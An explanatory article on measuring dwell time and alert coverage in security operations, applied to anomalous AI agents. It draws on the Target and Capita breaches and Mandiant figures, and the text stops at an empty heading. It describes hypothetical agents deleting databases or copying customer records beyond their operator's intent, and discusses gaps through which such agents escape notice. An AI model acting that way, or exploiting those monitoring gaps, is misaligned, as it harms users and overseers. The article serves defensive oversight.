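# Measuring whether anyone responds to anomalous AI agents: dwell time and alert coverage

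## What dwell time and alert coverage measure

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running code or submitting web forms, over many steps. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and do office tasks, often with nobody watching each step as it happens. They usually keep a transcript, which is the stored record of an agent's reasoning, its actions and the results. Agents occasionally do something outside what their operator meant or expected. Such an action is an anomaly, whether or not it causes harm. Examples include deleting a customer database during a routine clean-up and opening a harmless file the agent had no reason to read.

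Companies look for anomalies with methods from computer security. A rule or a second AI model checks the records and raises an alert, a notice that an action may need attention. An organisation's security operations centre (SOC) is the team that receives and investigates its alerts. Very little of what a company records reaches that team. At a US Senate Commerce Committee hearing in March 2014, John Mulligan, then chief financial officer of the retailer Target, testified that his company logged more than a billion activities on an average day (*Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches*, 2015). Software cut these to a few hundred events for the SOC, roughly one for every few million logged, and the staff there opened dozens of cases.

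A company can have all of this in place and still do nothing when an agent misbehaves. Dwell time and alert coverage measure whether anyone responds. Dwell time is the time from the start of an anomalous action or intrusion until the responsible organisation detects it. Alert coverage is the share of alerts that someone investigates to a recorded decision. Both depend on which events in a longer chain the person measuring chooses as the start and end points.

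### The chain from action to containment

When everything works, an anomaly leaves a timestamp at each of these steps:

| Time | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| t0 | Action | The agent or intruder begins the anomalous action |
| t1 | Record | The system writes the action to a transcript or log |
| t2 | Alert | A rule or model raises a notice about it |
| t3 | Investigation | A person, or software with authority to decide, opens the alert |
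| t4 | Decision | The investigator records a verdict: harmless, or in need of a response |
| t5 | Containment | Someone stops the action or keeps the problem from spreading |
| t6 | Notification | The organisation tells those affected |

The recording delay runs from t0 to t1, and the alerting delay from t1 to t2. Both are automated and can be very short. The alert then waits in a queue from t2 to t3. Expel's *Performance SOC metrics, part 1*, a guide from a company that runs SOCs for other firms, calls this wait "alert latency". Investigation time runs from t3 to t4. Response time runs from detection to t5, and notification delay from detection to t6.

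Detection should be recorded at t4, and only if the verdict is right. If an analyst opens an alert on a real intrusion and closes it as harmless, the dwell time keeps running. Many security products instead record detection at t2, when the alert fires. But the organisation learns nothing from an alert until someone opens it, and stopping the clock at t2 leaves out the time the alert spends in the queue, which shows whether anyone is looking. NHIMG's *How should security teams measure detection latency for AI agent incidents?*, a guide from a site on the security of non-human accounts, likewise points out that the first usable signal of an agent incident may arrive long before an analyst has enough context to classify it.

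Some anomalies follow a different sequence. A blocking monitor checks an action before it runs and can stop it, so the alert precedes the action and the dwell time is zero. Offline monitoring checks transcripts after the agent has acted, so an anomaly may go unchecked for as long as the interval between checks. A retrospective review is a one-off search of old transcripts for problems that everybody missed at the time, so t2 may fall months after t1. An outsider may also notice an anomaly first and tell the organisation, in which case detection can happen without an alert. An anomaly that nobody ever finds has a t0 and perhaps a t1, but its dwell time can't be calculated.

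The usual reference for the terms "event" and "incident" is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose current guidance is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The guidance defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets. An incident is an occurrence that jeopardises information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates the law, a security policy or an acceptable-use policy. A harmless anomaly may therefore be an event without ever becoming an incident. A policy violation needs no attacker, so an agent that breaks its operator's rules unprompted can count as an incident, although every example the guidance lists involves an attacker.

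In the same source, containment means preventing an incident from expanding. Removing its causes and restoring the systems come later. Notification means formally informing customers, employees, regulators or others affected. The source uses "escalation" more narrowly than common speech does, for adding resources or changing time frames, and uses "elevation" for bringing in higher management. In the wider sense most people would recognise, escalation is passing an alert or observation to someone with the authority to act on it. An analyst who spots a rogue agent but cannot switch it off has to escalate, and the time this takes is part of the response time.

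### Where usage differs

NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, which the 2025 guidance replaced, lists several elapsed times but no single figure called dwell time. It includes the time from the beginning of the incident to its discovery, to the first assessment of its impact, and to each later stage of handling. It also includes how long the team took to respond to the first report and how long it took to tell management. The time from the beginning of the incident to its discovery matches the ordinary meaning of dwell time.

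Practitioners have defined dwell time less consistently. *Using Metrics to Mature Incident Response Capabilities* (2014), a white paper from Mandiant, a firm that investigates intrusions, counts dwell time past detection, until the organisation has notified the affected stakeholders. It divides this period into detecting, reviewing, analysing, identifying the affected machines and notifying, because each part points to a different weakness. A long wait between detection and review, for example, suggests too few staff. Mandiant's yearly reports now use a shorter period, which SecurityWeek defines as the number of days an attacker is present before being detected. SecurityWeek gives a median of 14 days for 2025, which can only include intrusions that somebody eventually found.

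Other writers treat dwell time and "mean time to detect" as the same measure. Bradshaw (2024), in *Let the Dominos Fall! SOC and IR Metrics for ROI*, a blog post for the security vendor Darktrace, explicitly equates them, but he counts from the earliest point at which the organisation could have detected the intrusion. His definition therefore excludes any time when the intruder was not visible to any tool. The two also differ statistically, because dwell time describes a single intrusion, while mean time to detect is an average over many. One intrusion that lasted a year can raise the mean a lot while hardly changing the median.

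Measures of what happens after detection also vary. Corelight's *What is MTTR?* points out that the R in MTTR may stand for respond, recover or resolve, and that organisations define each differently. N-able, a software company, measures "time to contain" from the first malicious activity, while many others start at detection. If an intrusion runs for 30 days before anyone notices it and is contained three days later, N-able's method gives 33 days and the other gives 3. A published figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which events start and end the measurement.

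NHIMG's guide reports no agreed starting point for dwell time when several agents work together. Some teams time from the first suspicious action by any agent, and others from the first policy violation they can attribute to a particular agent. If an agent has to wait for a person to approve an action, that wait may be part of the design and should not count as slow detection. The guide gives advice without measurements to support it, but its main recommendation, to keep every timestamp separately and compare time to containment with how far the agent had got, seems sound. An hour's dwell time is much more serious if the agent was deleting files than if it was reading them.

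### Three rates, and what they multiply to

Time measures describe only the anomalies that someone caught. Measuring how many are caught requires three rates, which people often conflate as "coverage".

Monitoring coverage is the share of agents, or of agent actions, that the organisation records and checks at all. Calculating it takes an inventory: a company that does not know how many agents its staff have started cannot say what share it monitors. Detection rate is the share of truly bad actions that raise an alert. Nobody can read it off the logs, because the bad actions that raised no alert look like everything else there. The usual way to estimate it is to plant known bad actions and count how many set something off. Alert coverage is the easy one to compute, since a ticket system holds both numbers:

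*alert coverage = alerts investigated to a recorded decision ÷ alerts raised in the same period*

If a SOC receives 1,200 alerts in June and investigates 480 of them to a decision, its alert coverage for June is 40%. The investigated alerts have to come from the same 1,200, because a team that also counted alerts from May's backlog could report coverage above 100%.

Vendors use other names for roughly this ratio. Barros (2026) calls it the investigation coverage rate in *5 Things to Measure in an AI-Driven SOC (That Didn't Exist Before)*. Security Arsenal has an "alert-to-investigation ratio", which counts only alerts that a human analyst reviews. It uses "coverage" to mean the share of known attack techniques for which the SOC has at least one detection rule. A SOC could have high coverage in this sense and still leave most of its alerts unopened.

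Alert coverage also requires a definition of an investigation. Many SOCs have rules that close certain alerts automatically. These closures leave a record, but nobody has examined the evidence, and counting them would let a team raise its coverage by writing a broader rule. Software that does examine the evidence is harder to classify. If an AI system investigates every alert, coverage is always 100%, and the useful measure is then how often the system's verdicts are right.

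The rates matter together because a bad action has to survive all of them to get a proper response. Suppose that a company records 90% of its agents' actions, that 70% of the bad actions on record raise an alert, that the SOC investigates 40% of alerts, and that it judges 90% of those correctly. Then

0.90 × 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.227

and about 23% of bad actions get a correct response. Out of 1,000 bad actions, 100 leave no record. Another 270 leave a record and raise no alert. Of the 630 that do raise one, 378 sit uninvestigated and analysts wrongly dismiss about 25, which leaves 227. The numbers are invented, but they show how a company could truthfully advertise 90% monitoring and 90% accuracy while missing three bad actions in four. They also show where effort would pay. Lifting the detection rate from 70% to 90% brings the result to 29%. Doubling alert coverage to 80% brings it to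 45%.

The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that a bad action's chance of passing one step doesn't depend on features that affect its chance at another. The 40% is the least reliable figure. A SOC measures it over all its alerts, including false positives (alerts on actions that turn out to be harmless). Applying it to alerts on bad actions assumes that analysts choose which alerts to open at random.

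No SOC has the staff to treat every alert alike, so SOCs rank alerts by severity and start with the most severe. Nelson and colleagues tell organisations not to handle incidents on a first-come, first-served basis. If the ranking is good, and 90% of the alerts on bad actions land in the 40% that the team investigates, the share of bad actions with a correct response is 51%, compared with 23% if the team treated every alert alike. If the ranking is bad and only 10% of those alerts land there, the share falls to 6%, although alert coverage is still 40%.

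Bad ranking is a realistic worry with agents, because an agent that misuses permissions its operator gave it may leave behind no malware or stolen password, the sort of traces that raise a severity score. Low-ranked alerts can be real incidents in ordinary security work too. An account from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes an analyst who declared real incidents within ten minutes from low-severity alerts. Independence can also fail earlier, when actions are recorded. If the unrecorded 10% of actions come from agents that employees started without telling the security team, those actions may well be worse than average.

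### The Target breach of 2013

In late 2013, intruders stole about 40 million payment card numbers from Target, along with personal details of up to 70 million people. The case is useful even though it didn't involve AI, because the detection tools worked, the alerts reached people, and most steps in the chain have public dates.

The fullest timeline is in the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The committee's majority staff compiled the report from press coverage and outside technical analyses, since Target had not finished its own forensic work. Mulligan's testimony, given the same day, supports four of the dates: the entry on 12 November (which he qualified with "it appears"), the Justice Department's warning on 12 December, the removal of malware on 15 December and the public announcement on 19 December. The alert dates come from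 reporting by *Bloomberg Businessweek*.

The intruders got into Target's network with credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor. Between 15 and 28 November they tested card-reading malware on a small number of tills, and by 30 November they had it on most of Target's tills. That day they also installed software on a Target server to send the stolen data out of the network. FireEye, a malware detection tool that Target had bought that year, raised an urgent alert at each installation, three on 30 November and two more around midnight on 2 December, when the intruders updated their software. Symantec's antivirus product had already flagged the same server around 28 November. According to Reuters' *Target missed early alert of credit card data breach* (2014), security staff in Bangalore saw the FireEye alerts of 30 November and notified Target officials in Minneapolis.

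| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Entry, 12 November | Symantec detection, about 28 November | about 16 days |
| Entry, 12 November | First FireEye alerts, 30 November | 18 days |
| First FireEye alerts, 30 November | Stolen data starts to leave, 2 December | 2 days |
| First FireEye alerts, 30 November | Justice Department warns Target, 12 December | 12 days |
| Entry, 12 November | Justice Department warns Target, 12 December | 30 days (dwell time) |
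| Justice Department warns Target, 12 December | Target removes most of the malware, 15 December | 3 days (response time) |
| Justice Department warns Target, 12 December | Public announcement, 19 December | 7 days (notification delay) |

Several of these figures depend on the definitions used. If detection means the first FireEye alert, dwell time is 18 days and excludes the next twelve, when the damage occurred. If it means the day Target confirmed the intrusion, 15 December, dwell time is 33 days and the notification delay is four. Three days may also understate the response time. Target said it had cleared "virtually all" its registers on 15 December, but it listed cards used through 18 December as affected, so full containment may have taken six days. People whose personal details the intruders took, as distinct from their card numbers, heard nothing until 10 January, 29 days after the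 warning.

The two-day interval mattered most. *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (2014), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, quotes passages from the *Businessweek* article stressing that the alerts came before the intruders had begun sending data out. A correct decision on 30 November or 1 December would still have left Target with malware on its tills, but would probably have kept the card numbers inside its network.

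What happened to the alerts in Minneapolis remains unclear. The Senate Commerce Committee staff wrote that the security team did not react, but Mulligan told the committee that some of the intruders' activity had reached the SOC and that "our security professionals" had evaluated it. If nobody opened the alerts, alert coverage failed. If somebody opened them, judged them harmless and recorded that judgement, Target's alert coverage for those five alerts was 100%, and the failure was in the judgement. The second version is plausible because the alerts carried the generic name "malware.binary", and the committee's staff allowed that analysts who saw many such alarms could have taken these for false positives.

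With the invented rates used earlier, each alert has a 36% chance of an investigation that reaches the right verdict. If five alerts on one misbehaving agent were independent, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.64 to the fifth power, or about 11%. But alerts with the same label, from the same tool, sent to the same team tend to be handled the same way, because someone who dismisses the first can dismiss the next four for the same reason. The five alerts therefore give less protection than they would if they were independent.

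Target's FireEye tool could delete malware automatically on detection. MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014), citing the *Businessweek* article, reports that two people who audited the tool's performance after the breach said the security team had turned this function off. The security chief of another FireEye customer, the aircraft maker Bombardier Aerospace, said that was not unusual. Automatically deleting a false positive can break a working system, in this case a retailer's tills in the week of Thanksgiving. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to consider automating some containment and also to let staff choose containment actions by hand. But with automatic removal off, an alert has no effect until a person acts on it, so the organisation must have someone to do so.

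### A control and a dashboard

On paper, Target was well defended in November 2013. The Star Tribune reported that its FireEye tool had cost $1.6 million. The company ran its own SOC, and in September assessors had certified that it met the payment card industry's security standard, which Mulligan said had about 300 separate requirements. Mandiant calls measures like these implementation metrics. They track how much of a tool or procedure has been rolled out, and are finished when the rollout reaches 100%. They are popular with senior management, but they stop being useful once the tool goes live, because what matters then is how well people use it.

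A dashboard shows the number of agents under monitoring, the alerts raised this week and the trend since last month to whoever happens to look. NIST's 2012 guide criticizes this kind of reporting, using the example of a year-end chart showing that port scans, a common kind of probe from outside, had risen by eight percent. Such a chart takes time to make and doesn't help anyone decide what to do. A control, by contrast, gives each alert an owner, a deadline and a recorded action. Nelson and colleagues do not draw the distinction in those words, but their recommendations include all three. They suggest that certain alerts should automatically create a ticket and assign it. They also recommend tracking the status and expected time frame of every assigned action, and keeping a record of what investigators did, protected against tampering.

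Each alert needs its own owner and deadline. Mandiant's white paper gives a sample metric, time to detect, with a responsible manager and a target of under eight hours. These don't make it a control, because the target applies to an average, which the manager reports once a quarter as a line graph. If a team detects 99 of a quarter's 100 incidents in four hours each and the last in twelve days, the average is 6.8 hours, so the manager meets the target despite the twelve-day delay.

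Under a control, the first FireEye alert of 30 November would have gone to a named analyst in Minneapolis with, say, a day to decide. If the analyst had recorded nothing by then, the alert would have gone automatically to someone more senior on 1 December, while the card data was still inside the network. If the analyst had dismissed it, their name and reason would have been on file when the same server set off two more alerts the following night. Analysts under time pressure can meet deadlines by closing alerts without much thought, and the Cloud Security Alliance account warns that any metric changes behaviour once it becomes a target. Requiring a written reason protects against this, provided somebody regularly reinvestigates a sample of closed alerts.

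## Mandiant's yearly figure for undetected intrusions

Target took 30 days to learn of its intruders in 2013, which was quick compared with the median of 229 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated that year. Mandiant, now part of Google, has published figures from its investigations since 2010 in a yearly report, *M-Trends*, and its median dwell time is the best-known number of its kind. The median fell from 416 days for 2011 to 14 days for 2025, partly because of faster detection and partly because of changes in which intrusions happen and which ones people find.

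### How Mandiant calculates it

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers targeted attacks that the firm identified in its own casework between 1 January and 31 December 2025, during more than 500,000 hours of investigation. Mandiant counts each intrusion in the year it was discovered, so the 2025 figures would include an intrusion that began in 2022 but was discovered in 2025.

Investigators have to work backwards to find the start date. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2018* (2018), dwell time runs from the "first evidence of compromise". Mandiant's *M-Trends* report on 2011 lists the usual places to look for it, including Windows event logs, registry entries and the remains of deleted tools in system restore points. Intruders often remove their tools, and some reset the dates on files they touched. Mandiant reports that many companies keep logs for only 90 days to save money. But the average intrusion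 lasted 393 days when it involved BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that a suspected Chinese espionage group plants on equipment that ordinary security software can't monitor. When the logs are gone, the earliest surviving trace may be much later than the break-in, which makes the calculated dwell time too short. The error is probably largest for the longest intrusions.

Mandiant reports a median so that a few extreme cases don't dominate the figure. The drawback is that the median doesn't reflect how long those cases last. The longest intrusion in the 2018 edition lasted 2,085 days, and the median would have been the same if it had lasted twice as long.

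### The figures since 2011

The 2026 edition gives the whole series. Its column for intrusions that someone else reported seems to include those where the attacker contacted the victim, usually to demand money.

| Year | Median, all (days) | Median, victim found it | Median, someone else reported it | Share the victim found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | – | – | 37% |
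| 2013 | 229 | – | – | 33% |
| 2014 | 205 | – | – | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 52% |

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* (2025) describes the rise in median dwell time from 10 to 11 days as the first since the report began, although the median also rose slightly in 2017.

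Between 2017 and 2022 the overall median dwell time fell from 101 days to 16, but the share of victims who found the intrusion themselves (last column) also fell, from 62% to 37%. Those who did find their own intruders became much faster at it, but the drop in the overall median can't be explained by more victims noticing intrusions without help.

The mix of cases has also changed. Mandiant's 2011 figure came mainly from thefts by criminals and from economic espionage, where the intruder wants to stay hidden. In 2025, only 16% of the attacking groups Mandiant encountered were espionage groups. The median for espionage cases that year was 122 days, far above the overall median of 14 but far below the 2011 median of 416, so detection has very likely improved even for intruders who try to hide.

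### Who noticed first

For 2025, Mandiant gives separate medians for intrusions reported by outside bodies, such as police forces and security companies, and those announced by the attackers themselves. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gives the same breakdown for 2024.

| Who noticed or told the victim first | Share of cases, 2025 | Median, 2024 (days) | Median, 2025 (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim | 52% | 10 | 9 |
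| An outside body | 34% | 26 | 26 |
| The attacker | 14% | 5 | 7 |
| All cases | 100% | 11 | 14 |

An outside body such as the police can be first to report an intrusion only if the victim has missed it up to then. The 26-day group therefore contains the intrusions that were harder to spot, as well as the victims who were worse at spotting them, so the 17-day gap is not a fair measure of how much sooner a company with its own security team learns of intruders.

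The overall median rose by three days, even though the medians for the separate groups hardly moved and victims detected more of the intrusions themselves, which they did faster. This can happen because a median marks only the midpoint of its group, so cases on either side can shift without changing it. Over the same year, the share of intrusions found within a week fell from 45.1% to 41.5%. A three-day rise is too small to show that companies in general became worse at detection.

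### Four months and 22 seconds

Although the median is 14 days, about 38% of intrusions in 2025 went undetected for more than a month, and nearly 12% for more than six months. Cases involving North Korean IT workers had a median of 122 days, the same as espionage. These workers take remote jobs under false or stolen identities to earn money for the regime, and several went unnoticed for more than a year. They did not need to break in, because their employers had given them accounts and work to do.

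In some attacks, one group breaks in and a second group takes over, often to install ransomware, which encrypts the victim's files until the victim pays. The 2026 edition reports that the median time from the break-in to the second group's first activity fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant explains that the first group used to advertise the access for sale, but now often installs the second group's software directly.

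Only 9% of the 2025 incidents involved one group handing access to another, and the second group's first activity may be only its software arriving. The 22 seconds therefore do not mean that attackers typically do their damage before anyone could react. In one case Mandiant investigated, the hand-off took about 70 minutes, and the second group began exploring the network 45 minutes after that.

Defenders can use that interval if they take the first alert seriously. Mandiant describes a company where an employee downloaded a malicious program, and the attackers went on to steal customer data and deploy ransomware. During the clean-up, another such download let in a different group. The security team was already on high alert and removed the intruders within two hours of their gaining access, but it was reacting to what they did once inside. Mandiant points out that the damage might have been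 limited to one computer if the team had acted on the download itself.

### What the median leaves out

M-Trends can include only intrusions that somebody found. The longest intrusions are the most likely to be missing, which pulls the median down. Medical studies record a patient who is still alive at the end as having survived "at least" so many years, and standard statistical methods allow for this, which is called censoring. An undetected intrusion can't be recorded that way, because nobody knows that it exists or when it began.

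Mandiant's figure also leaves out intrusions that victims handled themselves. In the 2018 edition, Mandiant acknowledged that its clients were probably more likely to have heard of an intrusion from a third party, since a company that missed an intruder is less likely to trust itself to investigate. Leaving out the quick, self-managed cases pushes the median up. The two errors push the median in opposite directions, and nobody knows how large either one is.

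Firms with different kinds of clients can also report different medians for the same year. Sophos (2025), a security company that both investigates intrusions and continuously monitors customers' systems, found a median of two days across all its 2024 cases, compared with Mandiant's 11. For Sophos's incident response cases alone, the median was seven days.

Ransomware lowers the median for a different reason. Its operators have to reveal themselves to collect the money, so victims always find out. When the median fell to 24 days for 2020, the news site Verdict attributed part of the drop to the growth of ransomware, and Google Cloud (2024) also named it as a factor when the figure reached 10 days for 2023. In the 2025 ransomware cases where the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attacker, the median was five days. The outcome was bad despite the short dwell time, because the attacker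 had usually finished by then.

Ransomware has a modest effect on Mandiant's latest median dwell time. It made up 13% of 2025 cases, and excluding those cases lowers the share of intrusions found within a week from 41.5% to 40.5%. A rough interpolation from the published distribution suggests the median would be about two days higher without ransomware.

Finding old intrusions has the opposite effect and can make a company that has improved look worse. Suppose five noisy intruders and four quiet ones get into a company's network in one year, and the company finds only the noisy ones. The next year, five more noisy intruders get in. The company has hired people to search for hidden intruders, so it catches the new ones faster and also finds the four quiet ones from the year before. In the third year, five noisy and four quiet intruders get in, and the company finds each of the quiet ones after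 30 days.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy intruders, days to detection | 4, 6, 10, 12, 20 | 3, 5, 8, 10, 15 | 3, 5, 8, 10, 15 |
| Quiet intruders, days to detection | not found | 150, 200, 300, 400 | 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| Median dwell time | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Longest case found | 20 | 400 | 30 |
| Intruders still undetected | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In year 2 the company improved in every way, but its median rose by half. In year 3 it cut the time to find quiet intruders from hundreds of days to 30, but the median did not change. The year 3 improvement is visible in the longest case, while the year 2 improvement is visible only in the bottom row, which no real company can fill in.

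In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, median dwell time rose from 106 days to 175 in 2017. Mandiant attributed the rise to national police forces, which had begun to notify more victims and so uncovered old attacks. The median was 24.5 days for victims in the region who found the intruders themselves and 305 days for those who heard from someone else.

The rise to 14 days in 2025 is harder to interpret. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, thinks it probably reflects attackers' growing skill at evading defences. Defenders could also have found more of the intrusions they used to miss. Very old intrusions probably didn't cause the rise, since the share older than six months fell from 13.4% to 11.6%, while the share lasting between a week and six months grew. Either explanation fits the published figures for that range.

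### From intruders to AI agents

The start date is easier to establish for an AI agent than for an intrusion. The agent's transcript can show exactly when the first bad action happened, while an investigator of an intrusion has to rely on whatever traces survive. This assumes that the company still has the transcript and that the agent could not alter it. Mandiant advises clients to copy logs to a central store and to raise an alert if a source unexpectedly stops sending them, and both precautions make sense for transcripts.

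The bias from counting only discovered cases applies fully to agents. A company that never searches its old transcripts will report a short median dwell time, because it counts only the anomalies that were obvious at the time. If it later reviews those transcripts, its median may jump, as in year 2 of the example. It should therefore report anomalies from such a review separately, and publish the number found and the longest case along with any median.

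Among Mandiant's categories, the North Korean IT workers are probably the closest comparison to a misbehaving AI agent. Both work through accounts the company gave them, and their misbehaviour can look like ordinary work. The comparison is loose because an agent may not be trying to hide, but it suggests that 14 days may be too optimistic an estimate of how long a misbehaving agent could go unnoticed.

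AI agents differ from human intruders mainly in speed. Dwell time in days is a useful measure for human intruders because they usually need days to reach their objectives. Google Cloud reports that Mandiant's red teams, which attack clients' networks by agreement to test them, take five to seven days on average, so a company that detects an intruder on day two still has a good chance of stopping them in time. An agent with permission to delete a database can do it in seconds. Noticing after ten minutes rather than ten days lets the company restore the data and warn its customers sooner, but preventing the deletion would require a blocking monitor.

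Days are again a useful unit for dwell time when an agent repeats the action. If an agent copies customer records to the wrong server every night for four months, the dwell time is four months, even if each copy takes only seconds. A company that timed each run separately and caught the last one within the hour would record less than an hour.

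## How many alerts security teams investigate

Nobody publishes a yearly figure for alert coverage comparable to Mandiant's dwell time figures, which come from case records. The available numbers come from surveys that ask security staff what share of their alerts they investigate, and the results from 2025 and 2026 range from 37% to 72%. Companies that sell software for handling alerts ran or paid for all of these surveys, and a low figure helps them sell it.

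### The surveys

The main finding of a survey of 649 IT and security practitioners in North America was that enterprises investigate just 37% of daily security alerts. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, ran the survey for Crogl, which sells an AI platform for security operations and reported the result in *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (2026). Prophet Security, which sells AI that investigates alerts, has run two surveys. *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (Kohgadai, 2025) gives results from the first, which covered 282 security leaders, according to an article Prophet contributed to The Hacker News (2025). *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) summarises the second, which had 250 respondents. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* reports results from a survey of 1,450 security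 professionals by Vectra AI, another vendor.

| Survey | Respondents | Alerts a day | What the respondents reported | Implied alert coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet, 2025 | 282 | 960 (mean) | About 40% ignored or uninvestigated for lack of resources | 60% |
| Vectra AI, 2025 | 1,450 | 2,992 | 63% "unaddressed" | 37% |
| Ponemon for Crogl, 2026 | 649 | 4,330 (mean) | 37% "detected and investigated" | 37% |
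| Prophet, 2026 | 250 | Close to 1,000 (mean), about 100 (median) | 28% uninvestigated (mean), 22% (median) | 72% (mean), 78% (median) |

In Prophet's 2026 survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later "proved material". Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reported these as material incidents. In Kohgadai's account, though, "material" means that the alert risked exposing customer data, taking systems down or disrupting the business, so the 60% may include near misses. The figure is also a poor guide to how dangerous a typical alert is, because the median company in the survey leaves about 8,000 alerts a year uninvestigated and a single bad alert is enough for a yes. It could be too low, however, since respondents can only report cases that somebody later traced back to an alert.

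The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, runs a yearly SOC survey that could serve as a check on the vendors' figures. The survey's sponsor, Elastic, also sells security software, but the survey covers staffing and working practices in general. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) gives no figure for the share of alerts investigated. According to the summary of another SANS Institute paper, the 2025 survey found that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated, but Crowley's report contains no such finding. The report does give a typical team size of ten full-time staff, which can be used to test whether the vendors' figures are feasible.

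Prophet's figures are roughly plausible. Investigating 78 of 100 daily alerts at 45 minutes each, the median in that survey, takes 58 hours of work a day. That is the work of ten people who each spend six hours on alerts, though a staff of ten on five-day weeks has only about seven at work on an average day. Ponemon's figures are implausible. The average organisation in that study has seven people to manage its alerts, according to TechSpective. If they investigate 37% of 4,330 alerts a day, or 1,602, they have about two minutes for each, even working eight hours without a break. Either software handles most of these alerts, or "investigated" means little more than a glance.

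### Why the figures differ

Many respondents may be guessing, since 69% of SOCs in Crowley's survey still compiled their metrics entirely or mostly by hand. The two Prophet surveys also suggest that results depend heavily on who answers and what they are asked. Between the two surveys, the share of alerts left uninvestigated fell from 40% to 28%, while the number of alerts and the time per investigation hardly changed. Greater use of AI doesn't appear to explain the drop, because the reported share of teams using it also fell, from 55% to 40%. The industry is unlikely to have cut back on AI in 2026, so the samples or the questions probably changed.

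Averages add to the confusion because a few very large companies receive most of the alerts. In a hypothetical group of ten companies, nine each receive 100 alerts a day and investigate 80% of them, while the tenth receives 9,100 and investigates 30%. The median volume is 100 and the mean is 1,000, as in Prophet's 2026 survey. The average company investigates 75% of its alerts, but together the ten investigate only 3,450 of their 10,000 alerts, or about 35%. A survey of these companies could therefore report a headline figure close to either Prophet's or Ponemon's, depending on whether it averaged across companies or across alerts.

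The surveys may also be counting different things. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security operations, cites reported volumes from a few hundred to well over ten thousand alerts a day, with no standard benchmark. In the working SOC that *SherAgent* (2026) describes, filtering and removing duplicates cut thousands of raw alerts a day to hundreds. If filtering cuts 4,000 raw alerts a day to 400 and a team investigates 200, its coverage is 50% of the filtered alerts but 5% of the raw ones.

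Counting automatic closures can change the coverage figure even more. Ontinue runs security operations for other companies. Its post *Security Theatre* reports that its experts spent time on about 3% of customers' incidents in 2025, while automation with fixed rules resolved the rest. Ontinue's coverage is about 3% if it includes only the incidents people worked on, and 100% if it also includes those closed automatically.

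### What three analysts can handle

Suppose three analysts each have six hours a day for alerts, after meetings, handovers and breaks. At 20 minutes per alert, each analyst can investigate 18 a day, so the team can investigate 54. If 100 alerts arrive in a day, 46 must wait.

*SherAgent*'s user study found that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes for one high-severity alert. Other estimates vary widely. In *Do Your SOC Metrics Incentivize Bad Behavior?*, vendor advice from 2020, Palo Alto Networks considers 8 to 13 events per analyst per hour reasonable.

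| Source of the estimate | Minutes per alert | Alerts three analysts can handle in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks, 8 to 13 an hour | 4.6 to 7.5 | 144 to 234 |
| *SherAgent*, lower end | 10 | 108 |
| *SherAgent*, upper end | 20 | 54 |
| Prophet 2026, median | 45 | 24 |
| Prophet 2026, mean | 75 | 14 |

The estimates describe different amounts of work, from a quick sort to a thorough investigation. The same three people could therefore report 14% or 100% coverage of the same 100 alerts, depending on how carefully they examine each one.

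If the team investigates 54 of the 100 alerts that arrive each day, the backlog grows by 46 a day. After 30 days it reaches 1,380, more than 25 days' work for the whole team. If the analysts opened alerts in order of arrival, they would by then be looking at ones almost two weeks old. Investigating all 100 would take nearly six analysts on duty each day, or about eight employees on five-day weeks, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Any new source of alerts, such as AI agents that employees start running, makes the backlog grow faster if the number of analysts stays the same.

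SOCs therefore work from the top of a severity ranking. If the 100 alerts consist of 10 high, 35 medium and 55 low, the team can open all the high and medium alerts and nine of the low ones. The team doesn't open the other 46 the next day either, because that day's high and medium alerts come first. In practice, the SOC closes them unopened in bulk or lets them expire. This is a sensible use of limited time if the ranking is good.

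Even a high-priority alert may not get a prompt response. In March 2023 an employee of the British outsourcing company Capita unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. According to *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), a statement from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, Capita's tools raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes, but the company took 58 hours to quarantine the device. Capita aimed to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour, the ICO reports in its penalty notice. The intruder took about four and a half hours to reach an administrator account, so a response within the one-hour target would have come first. A week after the download, the intruder stole nearly a terabyte of data, including personal information on 6.6 million people.

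Capita's security operations centre was understaffed and had missed its response targets for at least six months. The alert would still count towards Capita's alert coverage, because somebody eventually dealt with it. A coverage figure therefore needs a time limit. It could be, for example, the share of high-priority alerts investigated within an hour.

### Real threats among low-severity alerts

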